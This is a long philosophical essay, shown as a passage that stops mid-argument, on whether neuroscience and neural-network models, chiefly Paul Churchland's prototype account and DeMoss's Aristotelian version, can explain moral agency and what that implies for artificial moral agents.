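# Whether neuroscience and neural networks can explain moral agency, and what follows for artificial moral agents

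## What moral agency is and what it would take to explain it

Moral agency is the capacity to act on moral considerations and to answer for what one does. Ordinary adults have it, and people assume this when they blame, thank and forgive one another. Philosophers have long traced it to reason or free will, and since the 1980s some have looked for it in the brain. Paul Churchland, Patricia Churchland and William Casebeer, philosophers who draw heavily on neuroscience, treat moral agency as a natural capacity of brains that can be studied with the same methods as vision or memory. Part of the case rests on artificial neural networks, computer models that learn from examples and whose simple units stand in for nerve cells. DeMoss, in *Aristotle, Connectionism, and the Morally Excellent Brain*, follows Paul Churchland and claims that a brain can be morally excellent and that the theory of neural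 networks can explain how. If so, a machine with the right organisation might be a moral agent too. But "moral agency" covers several things that can occur separately, and explaining one may not explain the others.

### Agents, patients and causes

A moral agent is a being that can act on moral considerations and that others can rightly hold answerable for what it does. Haksar (1998), in *Moral agents*, adds that moral agents are accountable for at least some of their conduct, so a being can be a moral agent without being responsible for everything it does.

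A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. Haksar reports that Kantians hold that persons are the only agents and the only patients, so cruelty to an animal is wrong because it may indirectly harm persons. Utilitarians count every being with feelings as a patient. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) gives the example of a bear that takes food from campers. The bear is not a thief, because moral requirements do not apply to it, but a camper who tortured it for fun would wrong it. It is less clear whether something could be an agent without being a patient, and the answer depends partly on whether moral agency requires consciousness.

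Causing harm is not enough for agency either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. That person has an excuse, but an excuse leaves their general standing as an agent intact, so they may still be to blame for something else an hour later. A small child who flips the switch is exempt, not just excused, because nobody could reasonably demand better of the child.

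Himma, a philosopher who works on artificial agents, takes the usual view that an agent, unlike the child, can both choose freely and know right from wrong. He says this knowledge consists of having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, spotting the facts that make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in plain cases.

Much of that list looks like sorting, but a device that labels descriptions of acts "right" or "wrong" as reliably as any human judge need not be a moral agent. It may do nothing in response to its labels, and it may have learned only how people use the words. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, illustrates the second point with an anthropologist, who can know how a culture uses its moral vocabulary without sharing its moral beliefs. Moral cognition is the perceiving, judging, feeling and deciding that go into moral conduct, and a reliable classifier has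 at most part of it.

### Four test cases

A thermostat is clearly neither a moral agent nor a moral patient. If it sticks in January and a tenant falls ill from the cold, the thermostat helped cause the illness, but the tenant may reasonably blame the landlord. Formosa and colleagues discuss a toaster that burns someone's hand, and a better toaster with a warning light. The designers of the second toaster were concerned for the user, but the toaster itself makes no judgment that it ought to switch on the light. The same is true of a thermostat with a safe minimum temperature.

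A toddler is plainly a moral patient, but whether the toddler has any moral cognition depends closely on age. Levy reports that children as young as three distinguish moral from conventional rules. They judge that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that pulling hair is wrong even with the teacher's permission. Yet hardly anyone holds a three-year-old fully answerable for pulling hair. Parents still scold, and the philosopher Manuel Vargas has built a theory around such practices, on which holding people responsible is justified partly because it fosters the capacities that responsibility requires. Children can therefore sort acts correctly years before they are fully answerable for their own, with no sharp line between the two stages.

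Himma accepts that dogs, unlike trees, perform acts, but he denies that they can deliberate on reasons. There is a case for granting them more. In *Animal Morality*, Monsó, Benz-Schwarzburg and Bremhorst (2018) use Mark Rowlands's category of the "moral subject", a creature that acts from moral emotions such as sympathy but lacks the concepts and self-monitoring that responsibility needs. They cite studies in which canines appeared to console others in distress and dogs showed an aversion to unequal treatment. *How Dogs Perceive Humans and How Humans Should Treat Their Pet Dogs* is more cautious. On its account, the evidence suggests that dogs catch the emotions of others, but researchers are still looking for richer forms of empathy.

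*The Mental Homologies of Mammals* goes much further and counts many pets and working animals as moral agents, responsible for their acts as children are, because they learn the rights and wrongs of living with people and choose between them. The comparison with children weakens this claim, since small children are the standard example of beings we exempt from responsibility. A dog that has learned what its owner permits may also have learned only what gets it scolded. On present evidence, a dog is a moral patient and perhaps a moral subject, but its owner is responsible if it bites someone.

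People with psychopathy, a condition marked by callousness, shallow emotion and lack of remorse, are the hard case. They can reason, plan and recite the rules. The psychologist James Blair gave a small group of imprisoned psychopaths the task that the three-year-olds manage, and they tended to call every transgression wrong regardless of what any authority said. Blair suggested that prisoners who hoped for early release wanted to look reformed. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues later removed this incentive by telling participants that exactly half the listed acts were wrong regardless of the rules. The overall link between psychopathy and poor sorting disappeared, and they concluded that psychopaths have intact moral knowledge.

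Levy thinks this conclusion is too quick, and he seems to be right about what the new task measured. Blair had asked prisoners for their own view, whereas Aharoni's version asked what normal people would think, which tests an anthropologist's skill at describing other people's views. Intelligence accounted for 54% of the variance in the answers, roughly what we would expect if clever participants were working out a pattern in how other people use moral terms. The emotional component of the psychopathy score, taken by itself, still predicted worse performance.

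Other studies do not settle whether the deficit lies in people's moral judgments or in how they act on them. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, attribute it to choice. But *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, which studied volunteers from the general community and separated physical harm from emotional distress, found an effect on some judgments. A study reviewed in *Beyond Trolleyology* asked some participants for their own opinion of an act and others for society's opinion. Its results suggest that psychopathy involves both a different understanding of society's standards and different personal standards.

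Settling the psychology would not settle whether psychopaths are moral agents. Ramplin and Ayob's *Moral responsibility in psychopathy* contrasts an exempting view, common among philosophers, with a mitigating view, on which psychopaths are at least partly responsible and which clinicians and courts find more comfortable. Baxter's *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath* argues that psychopaths are not responsible for failing to act on the particular reasons to which they cannot respond. More data from the task would not end this dispute, because it is about what it takes to be answerable.

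### Three questions under one name

Someone who asks for an explanation of moral agency may be asking one of three questions. The first is how a creature comes to notice moral considerations, weigh them and act on them. This is a question about capacities, largely for psychology and neuroscience. The second is what makes it fair to hold the creature answerable. The third is what makes its moral judgments correct.

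Susan Wolf's story of JoJo, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, shows the difference between the first two. JoJo is the son of a sadistic dictator and grows up to be like him. He imprisons and tortures people, wants to do so, and is content with wanting to. Wolf argues that it may be unfair to blame him, because he cannot see that what he does is wrong. Philosophers called attributionists reply that his acts express contempt for his victims and that this is enough for blame. The two sides could agree on every fact about JoJo's brain, including how his upbringing shaped it, and still disagree about whether he deserves blame.

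These questions bear on each other. If answerability requires the ability to recognise and respond to moral reasons, evidence that someone lacks that ability matters a great deal. But the claim that answerability requires this ability is a claim about fairness, and it needs an argument. Moritz Schlick, writing in 1930, would have rejected it, because he thought a responsible person was simply one whom reward and punishment could motivate. Taken literally, that standard comes uncomfortably close to counting a guard dog as responsible.

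Explaining how someone reached a judgment is also separate from showing that the judgment is correct. A neuroscientist who traced every step by which a pupil multiplied seven by eight could explain an answer of 54 as well as an answer of 56, but would have to do the multiplication to know which was right. The same problem arises in DeMoss's example of a student who has been reading about animal rights and reaches for a ham sandwich. The student's brain has a category for suffering persons, suffering pigs now fall uncomfortably near it, and the hand stops. This account of the hesitation may be true, but with small changes it would equally well explain a student whose categories did not stretch and who ate the sandwich. DeMoss concludes that a brain is morally excellent through the "proper setting of its neuronal weights", but only the word "proper" indicates which student was right.

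Being correct about right and wrong does not make someone answerable either. A three-year-old can be correct that pulling hair is wrong without being answerable for doing it. A competent adult who sincerely thinks a cruel practice is acceptable is mistaken, and may well be to blame for it.

### Ways of explaining a capacity

The claim that neuroscience explains the capacities of a moral agent could mean several things. A higher-level description can relate to a lower-level one in different ways, and these have different consequences.

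A reduction shows that the facts of one domain are nothing over and above the facts of another. Physicists reduced heat to the motion of molecules. The temperature $T$ of a simple gas corresponds to the average energy of motion of its molecules, $\frac{1}{2}m\overline{v^2} = \frac{3}{2}k_BT$, where $m$ is the mass of a molecule, $\overline{v^2}$ its average squared speed and $k_B$ a constant. Given this link, one can derive why gas in a sealed vessel presses harder on the walls when it warms. Heat is still real after this reduction, and moral judgment would likewise still be real if it were reduced to brain activity.

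To eliminate something is to conclude that it does not exist. Many eighteenth-century chemists held that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston. But metals gain weight when they burn, and Antoine Lavoisier explained this by the uptake of oxygen. Chemists no longer had any reason to think phlogiston existed, so they dropped the term. An eliminativist about conscience would expect mature neuroscience to have no use for the idea. Paul Churchland has argued that even beliefs and desires may turn out not to exist. If so, Levy's argument would need restating, since it depends on whether the psychopath *believes* that hurting people is wrong.

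Functionalism is the view that what makes something a mental state is what it does, whatever it is made of. Clocks are often used as a comparison, since anything that keeps time and shows it is a clock, whether it uses a pendulum, a quartz crystal or dripping water. When different materials can carry out the same function, the function is called multiply realisable. Multiple realisability makes reducing clocks to one kind of mechanism look hopeless, and some philosophers conclude the same about minds. Others reply that temperature also takes different physical forms in a gas and in empty space filled with radiation, and that physicists simply reduce it case by case.

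Of these positions, functionalism leaves the most room for artificial moral agents, meaning built systems that really are moral agents. The hard part is still to specify what a moral agent's functions are and to check whether a given machine performs them, since a machine could produce the same output as a moral agent without performing those functions.

### How a neural network learns

Connectionist models treat thought as activity in a network of simple units whose connection strengths come from learning. Input units receive a description of something, output units give the result, and hidden units lie in between. At any moment each unit has an activation, which is just a number. Each connection has a weight, positive if the sending unit excites the receiving one and negative if it inhibits it. A unit $j$ adds up what reaches it and passes the total through a simple function:

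$$a_j = f\left(\sum_i w_{ij}a_i\right)$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of sending unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$, and $f$ typically maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Since all the units follow much the same rule, what a network can do depends mainly on its weights.

Training usually starts from random weights. In the common supervised method, someone supplies examples together with the desired output, say photographs of faces with a label for the sex of each person. The network produces its own output, and a formula measures how far off it is. A standard choice is

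$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (t_k - a_k)^2$$

where $t_k$ is the target for output unit $k$. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error, in proportion to the negative of the error's gradient:

$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{ij}}$$

with $\eta$ setting the size of the step.

An output unit might have two inputs, 1 and 0.5, with weights of 0.4 and −0.6. The weighted sum is 0.1, which the usual S-shaped function $f(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns into an output of about 0.525. If the target is 1, the rule with $\eta = 1$ raises the weights to about 0.518 and −0.541. The same inputs now give 0.562, slightly nearer the target. Hidden units have no targets of their own, so backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to work backwards from the output and find how much each earlier weight contributed to the error.

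After many such steps, a network may handle examples that were not in its training data. NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in 1987 to pronounce English text, first produced noise, then something like babbling, and eventually read unfamiliar text fairly well. No one had to write pronunciation rules for it. Similar cases tend to produce similar patterns of activity in a trained network's hidden units, and Paul Churchland built on this to develop his account of moral concepts as learned prototypes.

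The error formula measures only how far the network's outputs are from the target labels. If a bigot supplies the labels, the same procedure will reduce the error just as well and produce a network that sorts people as the bigot does. A low error shows that the network agrees with whoever supplied the labels, but the formula doesn't measure whether those labels are correct.

Brains are networks too, but nobody has shown that they learn in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry lists several gaps between these models and brains. Most models leave out the variety of nerve cells and the effects of neurotransmitters and hormones, which could matter for anything that depends on emotion. It is far from clear that brains have the reverse connections that backpropagation would need to carry error signals. Training also often takes hundreds of thousands of rounds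 of weight adjustment, whereas a child learns what a Segway is from seeing one and hearing its name. Large language models can now use a new word after a single explanation in their input, but their weights stay fixed when they do this, so they are not using the learning rule above.

Researchers have found more biologically plausible substitutes for backpropagation. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues, for instance, showed in 2016 that randomised error signals can approximate what backpropagation achieves with signals computed separately for each unit. DeMoss accepts that brains probably do not work exactly as trained networks do, but expects their many looping pathways to make some analogous procedure possible. That assumption is reasonable, but a philosopher who says a child learns fairness as a network learns faces is relying on a learning process in the brain that neuroscience has not yet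 identified.

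## Paul Churchland's account of moral knowledge as a trained network

Paul Churchland worked out this comparison between fairness and faces in a 1998 essay, which he reissued as the chapter *Toward a cognitive neurobiology of the moral virtues* (2010). He had already described scientific knowledge in terms of neural networks, and he thought morality would be a hard test of that approach. In the essay he suggests what each of fourteen topics, including moral learning, perception, argument and character, would amount to in a brain that works as a trained network. He did not expect this work to produce moral rules, and wrote that a complete theory of the brain would no more be a theory of distributive justice than a theory of how stars evolve.

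Training a network gives it a skill, so Churchland treats moral knowledge as a set of skills too. Some are perceptual, such as seeing at a glance that a joke has humiliated someone, and others are practical, such as knowing how to put it right. Ward (2005), in *Defending Ethical Naturalism*, connects this with Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. Churchland judges knowledge by how well a person continues to perform, whereas on the traditional view inquiry aims at having as many true beliefs and as few false ones as possible. His standard leaves open what counts as performing well.

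### From faces to lies

Churchland's model is a network, like one Garrison Cottrell described in 1991, that sorts photographs into faces and non-faces, male and female faces, and a handful of named people. The important feature is the activity of its hidden units when it receives a photograph. If there were only two hidden units, we could plot their activations as a point in a square. With eighty, the point would lie in a space of eighty dimensions. Churchland calls the space of all possible activity patterns in a layer of units the layer's activation space.

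Before training, photographs produce only noise there. Training divides the space up. Faces come to occupy one region and everything else another, the region for faces splits into male and female parts, and each named person gets a small spot inside one of those. The centre of a region is its prototype, the pattern that stands for a typical case. DeMoss gives the usual way to calculate it, as the average of the patterns that the training examples of a category produce:

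$$\mathbf{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{a}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_i$ is the pattern for example $i$ and $n$ is the number of examples. A new photograph produces its own pattern, which the network in effect assigns to the nearest prototype. This is why the network can recognize Bill in a picture that was not in the training set, or in a blurred one.

Churchland suggests that some layer of neurons in the human brain has an activation space with a similar structure for conduct. The space first separates what is morally significant from what is not. Within the significant part, it separates bad acts from praiseworthy ones, and divides the bad ones into lying, cheating, betraying, stealing, tormenting, murdering and so on. Similar vices lie close together. A second space, for the neurons that drive movement, does the same for social behaviour, and Churchland presumes that the two layers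 are closely connected.

Churchland labelled his diagram of this moral space a conjecture, and nobody had measured the space itself. With the face network, a researcher can read off the activation of every hidden unit for every photograph and see where the groups fall. Churchland had no such readings for lying and betraying in a human brain, and he did not say which layer of neurons to record from. Looking back in 2010, he thought that research had more than fulfilled his hopes. He listed findings about brain regions that are especially active during moral reasoning, chemicals involved in pair-bonding and trust, and mirror neurons, which he thought played a part in both understanding and imitating other people. These findings concern where the brain handles social life and which chemicals are involved, but they don't show whether betraying lies nearer to lying than stealing does, or whether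 such distances exist.

The psychology of categories gave Churchland some indirect support. On the classical theory, every concept is defined by features that all its members share, and no member is a better example than any other. Ward describes how Eleanor Rosch and other psychologists replaced this in the 1970s with the idea that membership comes in degrees and depends on likeness to a prototype. Lying seems to fit the newer theory well, since a forged will is a more typical lie than a misleading silence. But Ward notes that by the end of the decade Rosch had given up the idea that these differences in typicality directly mirror the structure of a category. People find some odd numbers more typical than others, even though "odd number" has a strict definition. So the fact that some lies seem more typical than others is weak evidence that the brain stores lying as a prototype.

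### Learning, seeing and arguing

Children build their moral prototypes slowly, from many examples. Churchland emphasizes the role of stories and fables, and above all of parents, who set an example and comment on what the child does. Children have to learn simple skills before sophisticated ones, and a narrow or lopsided set of examples produces categories that misrepresent the social world.

Churchland says that experience of failure drives learning in living creatures. He says little about what counts as failure, though this affects what they learn. For example, a child whose only bad outcome is getting caught may become very good at avoiding detection.

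Someone perceives a situation morally when it produces a pattern close enough to a prototype they have already learned. Churchland places this perception at least half a dozen connections in from the senses, and he expects it to share the quirks of ordinary perception. People jump to conclusions from partial evidence, and what they have just seen or heard affects how they interpret what comes next. A manager who has spent the morning on a fraud case may take a colleague's untidy expenses for theft. Pathways that run back from later layers to earlier ones carry this kind of background information, and sometimes misinformation, into perception.

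A small example shows how the distances work. The numbers are invented for illustration, and two units do the work of a whole layer. Put the prototype of lying at (0.9, 0.2) and the prototype of kindness at (0.2, 0.9). A friend asks whether you liked her speech, which was dull, and you say that you did. Suppose this white lie produces the pattern (0.6, 0.55). The distance from a pattern $\mathbf{x}$ to a prototype $\mathbf{p}$ is

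$$d(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{p}) = \sqrt{(x_1-p_1)^2+(x_2-p_2)^2}$$

The distance to lying is $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.35^2}$, or about 0.46, and the distance to kindness is $\sqrt{0.4^2+0.35^2}$, or about 0.53. The remark is slightly closer to lying, so it counts as a lie.

Now someone reminds you how nervous she was and how much an honest answer would have hurt. The pattern moves to (0.5, 0.65) and the distances become 0.60 and 0.39, so the remark counts as a kindness.

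Churchland thinks that in most moral arguments, each side draws attention to some features of the case and stresses its likeness to a favoured prototype, hoping to shift the other person's activation pattern into a different region. His example is abortion, where one side speaks of a mindless clutch of cells and the other of a miniature person. Philosophers have often described moral argument as deduction from shared premises, but Churchland thinks this description fits real arguments badly. In *Rules*, he later challenged the whole family of theories that base morality on rules.

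A case is ambiguous when it tends to activate two prototypes that call for incompatible actions. In the example, every point on the line of equal coordinates is equally far from lying and from kindness. The white lie starts only about 0.035 from that line, so a change of mood might be enough to move it across. A malicious lie at (0.85, 0.25) would be about 0.42 from the line, and it would take far more talk to make it look kind. Two people with the same upbringing and categories can therefore disagree about the speech because one of them happened to notice her shaking hands. One person can also swing between two views, as in Churchland's case of someone who wonders whether to tell a friend about a petty but hurtful remark.

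Other disagreements arise because people have learned different prototypes. Someone who grew up where polite untruths are ordinary good manners might have a prototype of kindness at (0.4, 0.8). The original white lie is then 0.32 from kindness and still 0.46 from lying, so it counts as kind without any argument. Going over the details of the speech again may not help these two people, because they differ about what kindness is, and changing that takes new learning. Churchland thinks even communication becomes difficult at this point.

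This explains fairly well why people argue more about how to describe a case than about principles, but it does not separate good persuasion from bad. If your friend had been calm and someone had invented her nerves to win you over, the pattern would have changed in the same way. Churchland's partial answer is that a wrong prototype produces wrong expectations, and as these fail, the brain may switch to a better one. For example, a teacher who has mistaken rough banter for bullying may see the supposed victim start it again the next day. This deals with mistakes of fact, but it helps less with the white lie, where both parties may already know everything that happened and have nothing left to contradict their expectations.

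### Character as a set of skills

Churchland regards the virtues as skills of perceiving, imagining, reasoning and getting along in social life, and a person's moral character as their particular profile of these skills. No two profiles are the same, because people start with different brains and have different experiences to learn from. Churchland thinks this variety is good, because a society learns more from a range of well-informed characters than from a single character imposed on everyone.

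Churchland rejects the familiar views that character consists in accepting certain rules or in having certain desires. A person might adopt a set of rules in one afternoon, or decide to put one desire above all the others, but moral skills take decades to develop. He therefore rejects the idea that a sudden conversion can give someone a moral character. A conversion can start the process, he says, but treating it as the end would be like awarding a high-school diploma on the first day of first grade.

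Churchland is right that resolve does not make someone competent. A man who decides to be a good father after ten years away still doesn't know which of his daughter's silences mean that she is upset. But it is hard to leave desire out of character entirely. Churchland's list of skills includes divining other people's interests and managing their behaviour, and a good confidence trickster does both very well. The trickster's main fault is what he wants. Churchland could reply that the trickster lacks other skills on the list, such as repairing social relations when they go wrong. But some tricksters are good at that too, as long as it benefits them. Aristotle, whom Churchland regards as the original champion of his view, distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, which can serve any goal.

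For Churchland, moral pathology is the partial absence or later loss of moral skills. In network terms, the person has failed to form a suitable hierarchy of prototypes, or fails to activate it normally. Churchland cites two neurological patients in support, but he thinks that most moral failings, especially minor ones, come from inadequate upbringing. Children in harsh surroundings may learn perfectly well, but what they learn works only passably where they live and gets them into trouble elsewhere. As adults they have a lot to unlearn, but their brains change less easily and, if they are in prison, they are among people who learned the same things.

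Churchland speculates that drugs might one day temporarily restore a child's capacity to learn in such adults. He insists that this would be useless without better resocialisation programmes, because no medical treatment could set the brain's roughly $10^{14}$ connections to the right strengths. He admits that all this presumes far more neuroscience than anyone had at the time. He also concedes that words like "normal" and "suitable" in his definition of pathology get part of their meaning from common sense and the law.

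### Whether recognising a goal supplies the motive

DeMoss tries to restore desire to the account. On his reading, Aristotle's good person knows the right ends, wants them, and sees how to reach them, and he argues that a network can do all three. Adults tell a child to give Bobby a chance to play, to return a ball that isn't hers, and to pay for a window she broke. She gathers from many such cases that fairness is the point of them all, a process Aristotle calls induction. Repetition also forms a habit, a disposition to act fairly. She needs *nous*, a kind of practical insight, to see what fairness requires in a particular situation.

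DeMoss describes deliberation and induction as mirror-image patterns of reasoning. In deliberation, a person starts from an end $E$, sees that some act $M$ is a means to it, and concludes that she should do $M$. In induction, the child starts from acts $M_1, M_2, M_3$ that she has learned she should do, sees that they all serve $E$, and concludes that she should pursue $E$. He adds that real people need not think in such formal steps. The induction is less secure than it looks, because returning the ball and paying for the window serve fairness but also keep the adults happy. The child cannot tell from the examples so far which of these is the end. We would have to watch what she does when fairness annoys the adults to find out which one she has learned.

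To explain practical insight, DeMoss asks us to imagine a crab with food to its right. The crab has to turn what it senses into well-timed movements of its arms and pincers, and displaying the word "food" on a screen would not help it. Churchland has written that intelligence begins with this kind of know-how, and DeMoss thinks practical wisdom is the same know-how applied to ethics.

So far the crab's appetite has been assumed rather than explained. To explain why a person pursues a moral goal, DeMoss claims that a single event, the activation of the right pattern in the hidden units, makes the person recognise the goal and thereby inclines them to pursue it. If that were true in general, the trickster would pose no problem, because anyone who really recognised the claims of other people would already be inclined to respect them.

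The arithmetic of networks counts against the general claim. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hidden unit responds to nearby suffering with an activation of 0.9 and sends it to an output unit that starts a movement to help. If the weight between them is 2, the usual S-shaped function gives an output of about 0.86. If the weight is −2, the output is about 0.14. The hidden pattern is the same in both networks, so if recognition consists in that pattern, both recognise the suffering equally well, but only one helps. The disposition to help depends on the connections after the hidden unit. DeMoss partly concedes this when he says that the way a face network displays its answer is presumably hardwired and arbitrary. Churchland's picture also has separate spaces for perception and action, and one of the two patients he discusses kept a high IQ after surgery while his conduct deteriorated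 badly.

DeMoss's best reply is that moral training works on both sets of connections together. The child practises sharing as well as spotting unfairness, so the habit and the concept develop together. That is plausible for most children, and it would explain why most people who notice an injustice feel at least some pull to act. But a person can still have the concept without the habit, as with a sadist, who has to recognise pain accurately in order to enjoy it.

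He also borrows an argument from William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, who wrote a standard introduction to connectionism. They hold that learning gives a network the goal of reducing the error in its outputs. But a network has that goal whatever it learns to sort. One of DeMoss's examples is a system trained to recognise mines on the ocean floor, and nobody thinks that system aims to protect ships. Reducing error is also a different goal from treating Bobby fairly.

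DeMoss can still claim that a network could have Aristotle's practical wisdom, provided that its training also shaped how it responds to what it recognises. He also claims that connectionism gives the best account of these capacities. To support that, he would have to compare it in detail with rival theories, and he does little of this.

### The dispute over moral progress

If moral knowledge is skill, moral progress is a slow improvement in the prototypes a society passes on. Churchland thinks it comes about much as scientific progress does. Legislatures and courts outlive their members and store experience in statutes and precedents, so a society can reach a moral understanding that no one could achieve in a single lifetime. Occasionally someone also unifies matters that had seemed separate. Physicists came to see planetary motion as a case of projectile motion, and Hobbes presented our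 various obligations as terms of a social contract. Churchland suggests that, in the brain, situations that used to activate many separate prototypes come to activate a single one, already familiar from another subject.

The variety of moral systems across cultures made Churchland sceptical about moral knowledge in his youth. He later decided that this variety proves little, because people have disagreed just as widely and reasoned just as badly about medicine and astronomy, yet scientific knowledge exists.

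Owen Flanagan shares much of this picture but doubts that there is moral progress. He thinks that moral outlooks mostly drift as economic and social conditions change, without getting better. Alasdair MacIntyre goes further and sees decline. In a reply to critics, MacIntyre (2008) recalls that his book *After Virtue* (1981) starts from modern people's moral disagreements and their inability to resolve them. He holds that virtues need close communities with shared practices, which modern life has worn away. One reason for this emphasis, according to *MacIntyre on Practical Reasoning*, is that people's feelings and emotions can be disordered, and they get their moral education through practices and relationships. Churchland cannot easily dismiss this worry, because if moral learning takes a long supply of consistent examples, people may well learn poorly in a society of strangers who disagree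 with one another.

Churchland answers by comparing morality with science. From antiquity to the seventeenth century, medicine, astronomy and alchemy formed a close-knit body of practice that drew on common ideas. Modern science broke it up into specialities whose members can hardly talk to each other, and no sensible person wants the old unity back. In Churchland's view, the Enlightenment did the same for morality, making diversity legitimate and setting up lasting institutions to criticise and compare different ways of life. This is a good answer to nostalgia, but it doesn't show that children now learn the virtues as well as they once did, which would require evidence about children.

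Churchland replies to Flanagan that he can find no difference between moral and scientific thinking, either in the brain mechanisms or in the institutions around them, so moral progress must be as possible and as likely as scientific progress. The claim about brain mechanisms gives this conclusion little support. Churchland himself mentions that Kepler was still casting horoscopes for wealthy clients, presumably with the same neural machinery he used to work out the orbits of the planets. Astronomy improved while astrology did not because astronomers had observations that could show them they were wrong, and they took notice of them. Andy Clark, another philosopher of cognitive science, accepts the same network picture of the mind but disagrees with Churchland about moral talk and moral progress in *Making Moral Space*, so the picture alone evidently doesn't settle these questions.

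So the parallel depends on whether anything corrects moral errors as observation corrects astronomical ones. One might object that scientists study a fixed world, whereas people remake their own societies. Churchland replies that both subjects have a fixed part and a changeable part. Scientists put unchanging laws of nature to new uses, and lawmakers can arrange social life in many ways without altering basic human nature. If so, bad arrangements could fail because they conflict with human nature, and those failures could expose moral errors.

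Ward develops this into a standard. He judges a way of life by how well people navigate their social world, much as a biologist judges how well a plant is doing in its habitat. Some correction comes from the surroundings. In Los Angeles between 1940 and 1960, for example, air pollution created complex pressures among businesses, private organisations and several levels of government, and social arrangements changed. Correction also comes from rival groups within a society, which criticise each other's outlook. Flanagan had defined "mere" socialisation as the kind that nobody examines critically, and Ward argues that real societies nearly always have some means of criticism and revision.

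Smog is an easy case because the people in charge have to breathe it too. The harm done by slavery falls on people whose complaints the masters can ignore, and societies have kept slaves for centuries while their rulers prospered. Ward expects a society that ignores some of its parts to collapse eventually. But that can take a long time, and the survivors can't tell from the collapse which of their practices was wrong. He also measures success by human interests and values, which themselves change along with everything else, so he still has to explain whose interests count.

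Kitcher (2012) has a view close to Churchland's. He borrows John Stuart Mill's phrase "experiments of living" for human groups' attempts, over tens of thousands of years, to deal with the difficulties of living together. Because these experiments are meant to solve a problem, they can fail. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, argue that there is more than one irreducible type of moral progress, and they are wary of fixing its content in advance. If they are right, Churchland's parallel may hold for some types and not for others. For example, a society trying to end blood feuds can count the dead and learn fairly soon whether its new courts are working, but it has no measure that obvious when deciding whether animals have rights.

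## Whether moral thought needs rules and language

Churchland thinks societies store much of their moral experience in statutes and precedents, which are written rules, but he gives rules almost no part in an individual's moral thinking. *Rules* (2015) starts with a definition from an undergraduate textbook: "Morality is a set of fundamental rules that guide our actions." Churchland thinks this misdescribes what goes on inside people who behave well, and that most Western moral philosophers have made the same mistake.

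Denying that morality rests on rules can mean that people don't consciously consult rules when they decide what to do, that their brains don't represent rules even below awareness, or that no rule describes how they behave. English speakers say "a big red bus" and not "a red big bus", though few of them could state the rule about the order of adjectives. They don't consciously consult that rule, and it is hard to say whether their brains represent it, but it describes what they say very well. Showing that people don't consciously consult moral rules may therefore show nothing about the other two claims.

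### Churchland's case against rules

Churchland first argues that some animals have moral perception, moral norms and moral retribution without any rules. Rules in the literal sense have to be expressed in language, which only humans have. But chimpanzees, wolves, baboons and lions live in a social order that adults have to respect and the young have to learn. An adult chimpanzee will scold a juvenile that steals food from an infant, and will even give the food back.

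He cites no field studies for these examples, but the primatologist Frans de Waal has described similar behaviour in detail, which Michael Stingl discusses in a chapter of *Moral Epistemology Naturalized* (edited by Campbell and Hunter, 2000). When chimpanzees fight over branches, the dominant male tends to break up the fight by siding with the underdog. If he favours his allies instead, the older females may switch their support to a rival. De Waal wasn't sure that rules guide this behaviour, because the chimpanzees enforce the limits but apparently do not teach them. The dominant male may simply dislike fights.

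Stingl thinks chimpanzees may have rules. He borrows a definition of a rule as an intentional act of blocking, with or without words. By this definition, a parent who puts out an arm whenever a toddler heads for the street is imposing a rule, but a car that happens to be parked in the way is not. Young chimpanzees persistently tease their elders, and Stingl suggests that they are finding out how far they can go. If he is right, chimpanzees have rules that they cannot put into words. The research on animals is therefore good evidence that a social order can exist without language, but weaker evidence that it can exist without rules.

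The second argument concerns Churchland's relative Aunt Betty. A stroke left her with global aphasia, a severe loss of the ability to produce and understand language in any form. She could still drive, shop, cook and follow a football game on television. She was trusting and trustworthy. When the family visited, she comforted crying children and shared out small pastries fairly. Churchland infers that she could no longer form or understand any rule, and that she did not need to in order to behave this way.

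Churchland's story about Aunt Betty is an anecdote about one person, told some thirty years later. He reports no test of her language or moral judgment and cites no research on aphasia. A proper test would use tasks without words, such as picture stories in which one person hurts another by accident or on purpose, and would compare people with severe aphasia to others of the same age and background. Even if Churchland describes her accurately, Aunt Betty had used language for decades before her stroke, so her case shows at most that a person can keep using moral skills after losing language, not that anyone could acquire them without it. Sharing out pastries also requires less language than most moral tasks, such as serving on a jury.

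Churchland gives the example of Lynn Westmoreland, a congressman who went on *The Colbert Report*, a satirical television show, to defend displaying the Ten Commandments in public buildings as the foundation of our morality. When the host asked him to name them, he managed three. Churchland presumes that Westmoreland is a decent man, in which case his decency doesn't come from reciting a list. But English speakers also use adjectives correctly without reciting rules, and someone who forgets the wording of a commandment against theft can still have a brain that represents a rule against theft.

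His argument from expertise is better, partly because readers can check it against their own skills. A basketball player can tell a novice to dribble towards the basket and pass to whichever teammate has the best chance of scoring. This doesn't explain how to dribble, spot a teammate's brief opening or fool a defender. A novice who memorised 10,000 further rules could not find the relevant one before the play was over. Some moral conduct is like this. In Churchland's example, a child sees Johnny trying to take a banana from Michael's lunch bag and tells him off within a second. But people also spend weeks deciding whether to move a parent into a care home, which gives them time to consult rules or anything else.

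Churchland uses chess to put numbers on the problem of time. A player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, and so does the opponent. The number of sequences in $n$ cycles of move and reply is therefore

$$N = (30 \times 30)^n = 30^{2n}$$

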